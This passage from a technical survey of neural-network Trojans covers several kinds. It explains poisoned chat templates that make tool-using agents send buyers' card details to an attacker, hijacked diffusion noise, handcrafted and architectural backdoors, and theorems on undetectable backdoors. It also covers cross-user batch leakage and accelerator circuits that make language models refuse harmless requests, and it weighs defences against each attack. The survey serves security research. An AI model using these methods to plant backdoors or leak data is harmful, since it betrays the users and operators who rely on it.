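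The consequences are more serious for agents that can use tools. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent an altered template and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials that reached the payment form, the agent sent the buyer's card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials without a payment form, it sent nothing to the server.

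Success varied more on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. The Trojan made the agent carry out the attacker's task in 69% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was never above 0.8%. In most of its failures, Qwen3-8B concentrated on the user's task or used up its token allowance while still reasoning, so its lower rate is not evidence that it recognised the attack.

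Defences meant to stop malicious instructions in emails or web pages had little effect on the attack, because the template puts its instruction where the operator's instructions normally go. On a second set of tasks, one defence reduced the attack success rate for Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent could no longer complete any ordinary task.

#### Random numbers

Image generators offer a different target. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text prompt. In the simplest setting, the noise z and the prompt c completely determine the picture:

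image = f(z, c)

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the software function that supplies the noise with one that returns noise the attacker chose in advance to produce a particular picture from a particular prompt. In 100 trials on three versions of Stable Diffusion, a user who entered that prompt got exactly the attacker's picture.

The prompt acts as the trigger, and without it the attacker has much less control. You, Zheng and colleagues measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two pictures are identical. With other prompts, the resulting pictures scored 0.22 to 0.28 against the attacker's picture, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for random noise. They describe the attack as independent of the user's prompt, but these scores show only a weak bias toward the attacker's picture.

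The attack is also less hidden than most Trojans. If the function always returns the same noise, then in the simplest setting a repeated prompt will always produce the same picture. A user who expects variety could notice this without knowing the trigger.

### What checks on the software can catch

Attackers have already got malicious code into software and model files that developers trust. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) lists the 2022 attack on PyTorch's test builds and a group of models containing malware that appeared on Hugging Face in February 2024. The paper does not report that either incident involved a trigger in a model's input.

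**Code review** can find altered loss code, an extra condition in a template or a replaced random-number function, because all three are readable, but a person has to read them. Automated tools mostly look for programming errors such as memory overflows, and Clifford and colleagues point out that ImpNet's code contains none. They think only a line-by-line reading of the compiler would reveal it, which requires the source code. When they examined a compiled language model, they found that ImpNet had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function in a program several times that size, which they considered too hard to find without knowing what to look for. Reviewing the compiler would not reveal a compilation-activated Trojan, because the compiler contains nothing malicious.

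A reviewer can compare a model's chat template with the original publisher's version, which would show the fewer than ten lines that the attack adds. Fogel and colleagues warn that this comparison would also flag the many legitimate changes that organisations make to templates. Still, the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to review each one. Hugging Face's scans did not flag an altered template that the researchers uploaded. When the researchers published, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes software for running models, had committed to a fix.

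**Signed builds** carry a cryptographic signature, which shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. Checking the signature would catch a tampered download or a counterfeit package, but not malicious code that got into the official version before the developers signed it. In a compilation-activated attack, both the compiler and the model could have valid signatures. GGUF files are usually unsigned, and many come from volunteers who convert and republish models.

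**A reference run** compares the deployed system's output with that of a trusted copy. For a compiled model, the copy can be the uncompiled original. Comparing them on a test set is not enough, since ImpNet and compilation-activated Trojans affect at most a tiny fraction of ordinary inputs. Comparing them on every live input should work better, because the original would still give the normal answer when the trigger appeared. But the operator would have to run both versions, losing the efficiency that compilation was meant to provide. Clifford and colleagues suggest running the compiled model twice instead, once with a little noise added to the input to disrupt the trigger. That also doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that withstands noise.

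A reference run cannot expose altered loss code in this way, because the Trojan is in the weights and both copies contain it. The developer would have to train a second model with trusted code, and even two untampered training runs can give different results.

The comparison takes much less computation for templates and random numbers. An operator can also pass each conversation through the publisher's template and check that the two texts match, without running the language model twice. For image generation, You, Zheng and colleagues recommend a hardware device that produces random numbers from quantum effects. In their tests, it reduced similarity to the attacker's picture from 1.00 to an average of 0.18 on one version of Stable Diffusion. Their system passes the noise directly to the image generator and never calls the compromised function, so any other trusted source of random numbers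 should also stop this attack.

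## Neuron-level Trojans, made by editing weights or structure

Someone who can edit a model file can plant a Trojan without poisoning any data or running any training. They can change the weights or add neurons and operations to the network's structure. The two kinds of edit differ mainly in how well they survive further training, which can overwrite a weight but not an operation that has no weights.

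*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) describes three people who could insert such a Trojan: a contractor who trains models for customers, an insider, and anyone who downloads a public model, edits it and uploads it again. All three have white-box access but don't necessarily need the training data.

### A neuron that responds only to the trigger

Suppose the trigger for the road-sign classifier is a row of three pixels in the corner of the photograph: white, black, white. White counts as 1 and black as 0. The attacker gives one neuron the weights 1, −1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5. The neuron's activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with 0, so its output is:

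h = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1.5)

| Pixels | Sum, including the bias | Output h |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 (the trigger) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| The other four black-and-white patterns | −1.5 or −2.5 | 0 |

The attacker then connects this neuron to the "80 km/h" label with a weight of 40. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign scores 9 for "stop" and 2 for "80 km/h". The neuron adds nothing without the trigger, so the network answers "stop". When the trigger is present, the neuron adds 40 × 0.5 = 20 to the "80 km/h" score, raising it to 22, and the network answers "80 km/h". With a large enough weight, the trigger produces the attacker's label whatever else the photograph shows.

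The neuron also fires when grey pixels roughly match the pattern. The values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 give an output of 0.2, which adds 8 points, enough to beat "stop" by 10 to 9. Ordinary photographs will sometimes contain a similar row of three pixels, so a real attacker would use a larger pattern.

Hong and colleagues show that a single neuron can also compute "not", "and" or "or". By combining such neurons, an attacker can build a detector for any condition that these three operations can express. Fitting the detector into a trained network is difficult because information about the trigger has to pass through many layers that are already used for other computations.

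### Early methods

*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Network Operations* (Clements and Lao, 2018) leaves the weights unchanged and alters the network's operations, such as the activation functions of selected neurons, so that a rare input produces the label the attacker chose.

In *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, Dumford and Scheirer searched for weight changes that made a face-recognition network more likely to accept a particular impostor, whose own face is the trigger. The changes also had to keep the network's error rates for enrolled people about the same.

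*PoTrojan* adds neurons to a pretrained model. Some detect a rare condition and others deliver the payload, while the original weights stay the same.

Extra neurons or a changed activation function show up in a comparison with the model's published design, but changed weights do not.

A later method by Qi and colleagues overwrites a few filters in an image network to form a narrow subnetwork that detects the trigger. Childress and colleagues report that it succeeded on more than 99% of images from ImageNet, a large public image collection, and reduced clean accuracy by less than 2%. The new filters are ordinary weights in an unchanged design, so retraining from scratch would erase them, although Childress and colleagues call this an architectural Trojan.

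### Program code hidden in the weights

*SIN²* (2018) stores a malicious program in the network's weights. A standard 32-bit weight has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and 23 for its fraction. Overwriting the last eight bits changes the weight by at most 255 parts in 2²³, or about 0.003%, which rarely affects a prediction. At one byte per weight, even the small digit-reading network with 238,000 weights could hold a 238-kilobyte program.

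This is a borderline case because the hidden behaviour is not part of the network's calculation. It counts as a neural network Trojan only if a particular input to the model triggers the program.

An ordinary framework only does arithmetic with the weights, so the attacker will often also have to alter the software to run the program, which makes the attack library-based. Trigger inversion searches for changes in the model's labels, so it would not help a defender. Rounding the weights to fewer bits would probably destroy the program, because code rarely works with many of its bits missing.

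### Handcrafted Trojans

Hong and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a reliable Trojan by editing the weights of a trained network. They first switch off neurons one at a time on a small set of sample inputs to find those the network can do without. From these they choose neurons that respond somewhat differently when the trigger is present, usually 3% to 10% of a layer. They increase the incoming weights until the neurons' responses to clean and triggered inputs hardly overlap, then strengthen the path to the attacker's label.

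Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, whose filters detect small patterns across the picture. The attacker can replace a few of these filters with ones that match the trigger. For deeper networks, Hong and colleagues also optimised the trigger to suit the existing neurons, much as Liu, Ma and colleagues did in their model-based attack.

They tested the method on four datasets and four types of network. The table compares some of their Trojans with ones planted by poisoning 5% to 20% of the training data. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of ten kinds of objects.

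| Network and data | Trigger | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, handcrafted | Attack success, handcrafted | Attack success, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | Checkerboard | 97% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Fully connected, SVHN | Checkerboard | 81% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Convolutional, SVHN | Checkerboard | 89% | 88% | 100% | 96% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 92% | 91% | 97% | 98% |
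| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Watermark | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception-ResNet, faces | Watermark | 98% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

Across all the tests, the attack success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by at most about three points. Handcrafting took a few minutes for the simpler networks and an hour for the face-recognition network. It also needed far fewer examples than poisoning. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, handcrafting reached a 100% success rate with 50 samples, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a similar result.

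### Detection and removal of handcrafted Trojans

Checks on the training data cannot find a handcrafted Trojan, because the attacker does not change the data. Hong and colleagues therefore tested defences that examine or repair the finished model.

Neural Cleanse searches for small triggers. On the digit-reading network, it flagged at most 10% of handcrafted models when the trigger was larger than 12 by 12 pixels, although the attack still succeeded more than 98% of the time. With a 4 by 4 pixel trigger, the attacker had to give up much of the attack's success rate to avoid detection. An attacker who poisons data can also choose a large trigger, so Neural Cleanse's weakness against large triggers is not specific to handcrafted models.

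Statistical tests for unusual weights did not reliably identify the edited models either. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis in general works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison. In large models, a Trojan's effect on the weights becomes too small to stand out.

To test removal, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean data for five epochs (complete passes through the data). They also tried fine-pruning, removing inactive filters until clean accuracy had fallen by 5%. These are some of the attack success rates afterwards, all for convolutional networks:

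| Defence | Data and trigger | Poisoned | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | SVHN, checkerboard | 97% | 98% |
| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 82% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, watermark | 96% | 92% |
| Fine-pruning | SVHN, checkerboard | 69% | 96% |
| Fine-pruning | CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 93% | 84% |

Neither type of Trojan was consistently harder to remove, and both usually survived. The toy neuron shows one way a handcrafted Trojan can survive fine-tuning. On clean inputs its sum is negative, so its output is 0 and stays at 0 after a small change to any weight. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient updates leave the neuron unchanged. Hong and colleagues set the biases of their chosen neurons to get the same effect.

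Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, planted a handcrafted Trojan in a classifier for German road signs and then fine-tuned the classifier on Belgian ones. The Trojan was gone after one epoch, whereas a BadNets Trojan faded slowly. This result is very different from that of Hong and colleagues, who fine-tuned on the same kind of images as in the original training. A new dataset may activate neurons that were silent on the old one, which would let training change them, but neither study tested this explanation.

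Hong and colleagues conclude that no defence can stop every Trojan, although for any given Trojaned network there is some defence that would detect it. They suggest asking the supplier for cryptographic proof that it trained the model by an agreed procedure. Such proof is difficult to provide at present, partly because hardware introduces small random differences between training runs.

### What the undetectability theorems prove

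*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some Trojans are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the Trojaned model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. The exact result depends on whether the defender can see inside the model.

**If the defender can only query the model**, the theorem covers any classifier. The attacker adds a subnetwork that changes the output when the input contains a valid digital signature. With the secret key, the attacker can sign any input by altering it slightly. Without the key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature or find an input on which the Trojaned and original models differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. It does not cover a defender who opens the model file, because the extra subnetwork may be visible there.

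**If the defender can see all the weights**, the theorem covers only certain simple networks. One kind, called random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer with random weights that training never changes. Only the output layer learns. Each hidden neuron computes:

φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

Here g is a list of random weights and b is a random number. An honest trainer draws g from a normal distribution. The attacker chooses a secret pattern s and draws each g so that g·s is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 1.5.

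A neuron for which g·x + b = 0.1 outputs cos(36°), or 0.81. If the attacker adds s to the input and g·s is 0.5, that value rises to 0.6 and the output becomes cos(216°), or −0.81. Every hidden neuron's output changes sign in the same way, so a classifier that answers yes or no according to the sign of their weighted sum gives the opposite answer.

Detecting the secret pattern in the weights would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. A similar theorem for a hidden layer of random ReLU neurons relies on the assumed difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data.

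The white-box theorems do not cover networks whose hidden layers have learned from data, a group that includes almost every deep network in use. They also do not show that ordinary Trojans, such as BadNets or the handcrafted ones, are undetectable. A defender may be able to disable a Trojan without detecting it, for example by adding noise to the inputs. The white-box attacks depend on the trainer choosing the random weights, so a buyer who supplies those weights and checks that the trainer used them would prevent these attacks.

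Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box undetectability to a large class of deep networks. In their construction, the Trojaned and honest models have almost the same probability distribution, so even someone with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The Trojan has a different payload, which lets the attacker take any input and find a very different one that the network maps to an unusually similar output. Assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard, nobody without the attacker's secret can do this efficiently.

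### Why retraining leaves architectural Trojans in place

An architectural Trojan has its logic in the computational graph. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, demonstrated one by adding a branch to ResNet, a common image classifier, that checks for solid red pixels. The company notes that the trigger could also be the model's own output, in which case the branch could change "cat" to "dog", and that a second model could detect the trigger. ImpNet's branches work similarly, but they are library-based because a compiler inserts them.

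Developers often copy a network's design from public code and train it on their own data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues planted a Trojan that survives this training. They connected the input image directly to a later layer through a detector for a small black-and-white checkerboard. The detector measures the white and black pixels in the same small area and multiplies the two results. In simplified form, a checkerboard of nine pixels with five white and four black gives 5/9 × 4/9, or about 0.25, while an area of plain white gives 1 × 0 = 0. Raising the results to a high power widens the difference. When the checkerboard is present, the detector adds such large values to the later layer that the network can no longer recognise the picture.

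Retraining does not remove this Trojan because nothing between the image and the detector has weights to retrain. The rest of the network could still learn to cancel the detector's signal, but only if ordinary training images activate the detector. The attacker therefore needs a detector that ordinary images almost never activate.

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, replaced this approximate detector with exact logic. For inputs of 0 or 1, the following formula gives 0 when a and b are both 1, and 1 otherwise:

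sign((1 − a) + (1 − b))

This is the NAND operation, from which one can build any other logical test. The formula has no weights, so it gives the same result before and after training. In one version of their attack, the finished model computes:

output = f(x) × (1 − d(x))

Here f(x) is the normal network's list of scores, and d(x) is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Scores of 9, 2 and 4 stay the same without the trigger and all become 0 with it. Retraining changes f, but multiplying its new scores by 0 still gives 0. Other versions raise the score of a chosen label, which the checkerboard design could not do.

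The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 before any retraining. With ten labels, guessing gives an accuracy of 10%.

| Trojan | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural, Bober-Irizar and colleagues | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| Architectural, Langford and colleagues | 81.4% | 10.0% |

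Bober-Irizar and colleagues then discarded the weights and trained the networks from scratch to recognise twelve celebrities. The BadNets and handcrafted Trojans no longer had any effect. With the architectural Trojan, the trigger still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. In their example, the network identified every face as Will Smith, an answer the attacker had not chosen and could not have predicted.

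Langford and colleagues tested twelve kinds of architectural Trojan on CIFAR-10. All had an attack success rate of 100% and did not affect clean accuracy. Training with and without the Trojan produced identical weights when the random settings were the same. Eleven slowed the model by 3.5% to 8%, and the other made it take more than 100 times as long to run.

#### The reported 96.2% success rate

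Childress and colleagues write that an architectural Trojan by Langford and colleagues kept a success rate of 96.2% after full retraining on ImageNet, while a BadNets Trojan fell below 2%. The February 2024 version of Langford and colleagues' paper contains neither figure and reports no retraining on ImageNet, so anyone citing the comparison should first look for it in the 2025 conference version. The claim that architectural Trojans survive retraining doesn't depend on this comparison, because it follows from the formula and the celebrity test.

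#### Finding and disabling the extra logic

An architectural Trojan is part of the network's graph, so inspection can in principle find it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any design with an unexplained direct path from the input to a late layer. This rule would miss some Trojans, such as one built by Langford and colleagues that reads only the network's output scores. Some visualisation tools leave out operations without weights, which hides most architectural Trojans.

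Langford and colleagues asked 11 people from a university computer science department, five of them undergraduates, to look for Trojans in model code. The participants had two minutes per model and knew it might contain a Trojan. They found the Trojan in 11 of 30 attempts (37%) and wrongly suspected one in 10 of 25 attempts on clean models. Childress and colleagues describe these participants as professional reviewers, which overstates their experience. The study is too small to show how well a trained security team would do with more time.

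A developer can also disable an architectural Trojan without finding it. Langford and colleagues put a small trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first layer changes the image slightly, so the detector no longer recognizes the trigger. This disrupted their Trojans with little loss of accuracy, but the malicious logic remained and another pattern could activate it.

### Leakage between users of one batch

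Most Trojans change the answer to the input that contains the trigger. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) designed one that affects other users' requests. Companies that run large models usually process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. Each request has its own place in memory, and the model should keep them separate. The Trojan adds a few operations that copy data from one request's place to another's when a request begins with the trigger.

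They inserted it into Gemma-2b-IT, a small language model from Google, and described three attacks:

| Attack | What happens to the victim's request | Reliability once triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Set | The victim receives output from the attacker's request | Certain |
| Get | The attacker receives the victim's output, and the victim notices nothing | Certain |
| Steer | The model's internal activations shift, for example towards refusing or giving a biased answer | Likely but not certain |

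The first two attacks cannot reveal the victim's prompt, because the model has already processed it when the Trojan activates. Steering can make the model repeat the prompt before it answers. In every case, the attacker's request must be in the same batch as the victim's.

Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that traces how data moves through the graph and proves whether one user's request can affect another's output. This gives a stronger guarantee than searching for suspicious patterns, but it holds only if the compiler adds nothing afterwards. The checker also does not look for Trojans that change only the attacker's own output.

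The checker found more than 200 models on Hugging Face that leaked information between requests even though nobody had planted a Trojan in them. The cause was dynamic quantisation, which chooses how finely to round numbers while the model runs. Suppose the values in a batch range from 0 to 2.55 and the model rounds them to steps of 0.01. One user's value of 0.44 stays the same. If another user's request in the same batch contains a value of 25.5, the steps grow to 0.1 and the first user's value becomes 0.4, which slightly changes the first user's result.

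### Scans of public models

Childress and colleagues report results from Guardian, a scanner made by the security company Protect AI. In about six months, it examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These totals include problems outside the computational graph, such as files that can run malicious code, and Childress and colleagues do not state how many issues involved the graph.

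One of the flagged files, SoccerTwos, contains a model that plays a simulated football game. Guardian labelled the file suspicious because part of the model's graph resembled an architectural Trojan. This resemblance is weak evidence, because ordinary networks can have complicated branches too. Langford and colleagues cite YOLOv5, a popular and harmless object detector whose graph looks as if it contains a Trojan.

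Childress and colleagues describe the scan results inconsistently. They call them the first confirmed examples of Trojans inserted when someone exported a model to another format, but they also write that no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate the flagged branches, which they treat as suspicious but unconfirmed. The second description fits the evidence better. To confirm a Trojan, an analyst would need to find an input that activates the branch and produces the hidden behaviour. Comparing the graph with the developer's original design would help show whether the branch belongs there.

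## Hardware-based Trojans, built into accelerators

A hardware-based attacker adds a circuit to the accelerator that runs the model. The owner can then check the training data, the model file and the software without finding the whole Trojan. So far this is a laboratory threat. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo et al., 2025) points to known backdoors in military-grade programmable chips, but acknowledges that nobody has seen widespread attacks on deep-learning accelerators in use.

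### Who could add a circuit

Engineers describe a new chip in a language similar to program code. Design software turns the description into a network of logic gates, and a factory makes the chip from that. Few companies do all of this themselves. The rest buy ready-made blocks from other vendors and often send the finished design to an outside factory. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) name four parties who could insert a malicious circuit, often without help from the others: the chip's designer, the vendor of a block, someone who intercepts the design files, and the manufacturer.

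An application-specific chip (ASIC) has fixed circuits, so the attacker must act before or during manufacture. A programmable chip (FPGA) takes its circuits from a configuration file, so anyone who can alter that file can add a circuit even after the chip is in service.

The attacker's main difficulty is that most accelerators can run any model, and their makers usually finish them before the model exists. A Trojan circuit meant to make a network misclassify stop signs therefore has to change the right values in a network that is unknown when the circuit is designed. The attacks below differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

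### Trigger circuits and payload circuits

A hardware Trojan has two parts. The trigger circuit watches for a rare condition and sets a single bit, t, to 1 when it occurs. The payload circuit then does the damage. Often it is a multiplexer, a switch with two inputs and one output:

- if t = 0, output = normal value
- if t = 1, output = malicious value

A photograph of a stop sign might score 9 for "stop" and 2 for "80 km/h". An attacker could put a multiplexer on the wires that carry the second score, with the real score on one input and a stored 22 on the other. The multiplexer passes the 2 while its select signal t is 0, so the answer is "stop", but it passes the 22 when t is 1, which changes the answer to "80 km/h".

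Ordinary chip tests are unlikely to set off a well-chosen trigger. A circuit that compares 32 bits of data with one stored pattern responds to only one of about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible patterns.

*Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective* (Xu, Arafin and Qu, 2021) describes three kinds of trigger: a hidden extra pin, a combination of values at one moment, and a sequence of inputs. The payload can alter the network's input, arithmetic, intermediate values or output. A circuit can also count, so a Trojan could wait until the chip has processed a certain number of images. An ordinary image classifier cannot do this with its weights alone, because it keeps no record of earlier images.

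### Early attacks and what they require

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, avoided the problem of the unknown model by assuming that the designer builds the trained weights into the chip. A malicious manufacturer then knows the architecture and every weight, but not the training data.

The attacker picks one image as the trigger and one layer as the target, and runs the image through the network to see which values enter that layer. A program then looks for a small set of neurons in the layer whose outputs can be changed to produce a wrong answer. It ranks the neurons by their influence on the labels, changes the most influential one, and repeats this until the answer changes. The trigger circuit has to recognise the values the image produces, and the payload circuits have to change the outputs of the selected neurons.

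Clements and Lao tested a hardware Trojan on a seven-layer network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. To make the network misread a chosen image as any wrong digit, the attack altered an average of 0.03% of the 5,880 neurons in the fifth layer, or about two. Making the network output a specific digit chosen by the attacker required altering 0.39%, or about 23 neurons, according to the detailed results, although the paper's abstract gives the 0.03% figure for this case. Both versions succeeded at least 99% of the time and left the network's answers on the test set unchanged.

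The activation function also affected how much of the network the attack needed. With random images as triggers and a chosen target digit, the attack needed 0.09% of the fifth layer when the function allowed arbitrarily large outputs, but 1.51% when it kept outputs between −1 and 1.

These were software experiments. Clements and Lao sketched the circuits but did not build them. Their trigger is also a single image, so the attacker cannot add it to other pictures the way they could add a sticker.

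In *Hu-Fu* (2018), the attacker manipulates both the model and the chip. They train the network so that some of its weights form a second, malicious network. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues describe one example in which these are five of the nine weights in a three-by-three filter, arranged in a cross. Normally the chip uses all the weights. When a signal arrives on an extra wire, the chip skips some of the multiplications and the malicious network takes over. The attacker doesn't have to alter the picture, but somebody has to send the signal, which is difficult if the device is out of reach. A trigger based on a sensor reading, which Jin and colleagues mention for one hardware design, would avoid that problem.

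*Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes the attack that needs the least knowledge, a Trojan in the memory controller, the circuit that moves data in and out of memory. Jin and colleagues noted that it requires no information about the model's parameters. The trigger circuit recognises a particular image from memory-access patterns and simple statistics, such as the proportion of black to white. According to Xu and colleagues, the payload resets the input data to zero, both in this attack and in a later version, *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). This can make the model fail at a chosen moment, but the attacker has no obvious way to choose which wrong answer it gives, because that depends on the model.

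### Swapping weights inside the accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues wanted both advantages: a chip whose maker knows nothing about the model, and a wrong answer of the attacker's choice. Their solution is a circuit that the attacker programs later. The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker adds the circuit to the accelerator's design. It can store replacement weights but does not contain any yet.
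2. Once the product is in use, the attacker extracts the model from a device and works out a small set of weight changes that would give it a Trojan.
3. The attacker loads the changed weights into the circuit, for example through a remote update or while a car is in a workshop.
4. Whenever that model runs, the circuit swaps in the changed weights on their way to the arithmetic units.

Different people can carry out the stages, and the attacker could put the circuit in every car in a series but program it in only a few. However, the attack requires access both to the chip's design or manufacture and to the device after it has left the factory.

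#### Finding a small set of changes

Warnecke and colleagues aimed to make a classifier for German road signs read a stop sign as "right of way" when a patch covered 6.25% of the picture. Instead of using the training data, they photographed 30 stop signs in their own city. They retrained only the last layer, penalizing every change to the original weights, and then kept only the largest changes.

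The number of changes matters because the circuit has to store each new weight. Before quantisation (rounding the weights to fewer bits), changing seven weights was enough for an attack success rate of 90%.

Quantisation makes this harder, because one large change can affect all the other weights. Eight bits allow 256 levels, which have to cover the range from the smallest weight to the largest. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart. Raising one weight to 5 widens the gap to about 0.024, so nearly every weight gets a different stored value. One version of the attack needed only two large changes before rounding, but 43,739 stored values differed afterwards. Warnecke and colleagues therefore used a penalty that favours smaller changes.

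On the real accelerator, changing 30 weights gave an attack success rate of 78.15%, and the rate levelled off at about 83% with 40 or more. Clean accuracy stayed at about 94%, the same as for the quantised model without a Trojan. Warnecke and colleagues describe the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that percentage matches the last layer alone, which has about 44,000 weights (1,024 neurons times 43 kinds of sign). The 30 weights would be a far smaller share of the whole network.

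#### How the circuit makes the swap

An accelerator is usually too small to hold a whole model, so it loads the weights from main memory in pieces. Each load instruction contains the address of the data. The Trojan checks this address against a stored list. If the address is on the list, a row of bits marks which 16-byte lines in the transfer to replace, and a multiplexer substitutes stored lines for them. The swap takes place before any calculation and adds no clock cycles. The circuit increased the accelerator's size by 0.24%.

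The circuit swaps the weights every time the target model runs, regardless of the input image, and the new weights then respond to the patch. The attack therefore requires both the memory address that activates the circuit and the patch on the sign that activates the payload.

### Why the model file and the software stay clean

The Trojaned version of the model exists only inside the accelerator, during a calculation. The file on disk, the copy in main memory and the program that runs the model are unchanged, so a checksum of the file matches the developer's, and anyone who runs trigger inversion on the file is examining a clean model.

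Replacing or updating the model does not reliably stop the attack either. After Warnecke and colleagues fine-tuned three models for 20 epochs, the same kind of weight changes still had a high success rate. The circuit is also more dependable than physical faults in unmodified memory, where a single bit flip can take days.

Warnecke and colleagues used a programmable chip, so they could load the replacement weights by updating its configuration file. A fixed chip would need a separate loading mechanism, which they did not build.

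### Splitting a Trojan between model and chip

In *HAMLOCK*, the attacker edits the model so that a few neurons respond strongly to the trigger without changing the model's output. A circuit in the accelerator monitors these neurons and changes the output when they respond. The edited model still labels triggered pictures correctly on a clean chip, and a clean model would not produce the signal that the circuit needs.

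This requires an attacker who can change both parts. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues consider a supplier of custom chips for small devices, whose customers hand over their models for installation. They leave out general-purpose processors and graphics cards. The supplier has white-box access to the model and, for the version with several neurons, about 100 clean images.

In the simplest version, one neuron in the first layer responds only to the trigger, so the circuit needs to check only the sign of that neuron's value. This neuron is much like the three-pixel detector described for neuron-level Trojans. A second version uses three neurons in different layers, and the circuit activates only if all three exceed their thresholds.

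To keep the circuit small, it compares only the exponents. The usual 32-bit format stores 20 as 1.25 × 2⁴ and 0.9 as 1.8 × 2⁻¹. A circuit that checks whether the exponent is greater than 2 can distinguish the two values without any arithmetic on the rest of the number. The payload circuit then adds to the exponent of the score for the attacker's label. Adding 3 multiplies the score by 2³, so the 2 for "80 km/h" becomes 16 and beats the 9 for "stop". (This works only for a positive score.)

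Amgain, Lobo and colleagues tested their attack on four image datasets. With one neuron, the attack success rate was 100% on all four, and with three it was between 93% and 100%. Without the altered hardware, the edited models gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of triggered images. Clean accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points.

The cost in hardware depends on the accelerator. These are the estimates for the three-neuron circuit:

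| Network the accelerator runs | Area added | Power added |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.10% | 3.39% |
| LeNet | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| ResNet-18 | Less than 0.01% | 0.01% |

The often-quoted 0.01% is therefore the best case. The circuit uses the same power in all three accelerators, but the VGG-16 accelerator uses so little power that the circuit adds a much larger percentage.

Neural Cleanse flagged none of the edited models, because the trigger does not change their predictions on a clean chip. Fine-tuning did not help much either. Even when the defender trained on triggered pictures, the attack success rate stayed at 89.5% or higher once the model was back on the altered chip. The model already labels these pictures correctly during fine-tuning, so training on them does little to change its response to the trigger.

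### The extension to language models

*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria et al., 2026) adapts the method to language models, which required changes to both halves of the image attack.

In text, the trigger can appear anywhere, and the surrounding words affect how neurons respond to it. Making one neuron respond more strongly raised the share of triggered prompts that the circuit recognised from 79% to 98%. But it also raised the share identified by WeightWatch, a detector that looks for the effects of weight changes, from 4.5% to 87.5%.

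The new circuit therefore compares activations with each other. It checks which activation is larger in each of up to eight pairs and activates only if every comparison gives the expected result. If each comparison held half the time by chance and independently of the others, all eight would hold for one token in 256, which is far too often in a long text. The attacker therefore selects pairs whose comparisons rarely all hold in clean text and edits one layer to strengthen the difference. With the chosen settings, the detector responded to 98% to 100% of triggered prompts and to 0.7% to 1.7% of clean ones.

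The payload also had to change, because raising one score cannot produce a sensible reply. The attacker edits the model's weights so that an unusual set of internal values leads to the kind of response the attacker wants. The circuit writes these values into selected layers once, and the model generates the rest of the text by itself. Ordinary prompts are very unlikely to produce the same values, so the edited model behaves normally on a clean chip.

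The table gives the share of triggered prompts that led to the attacker's response:

| Payload | Model | Clean hardware | Altered hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express dislike of the topic | GPT-2-XL | 3.4% | 93.7% |
| Express dislike of the topic | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5% | 96.7% |
| Express dislike of the topic | Llama-2-7B | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| Refuse harmless requests | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| Refuse harmless requests | Llama-2-7B | 9.4% | 99.7% |
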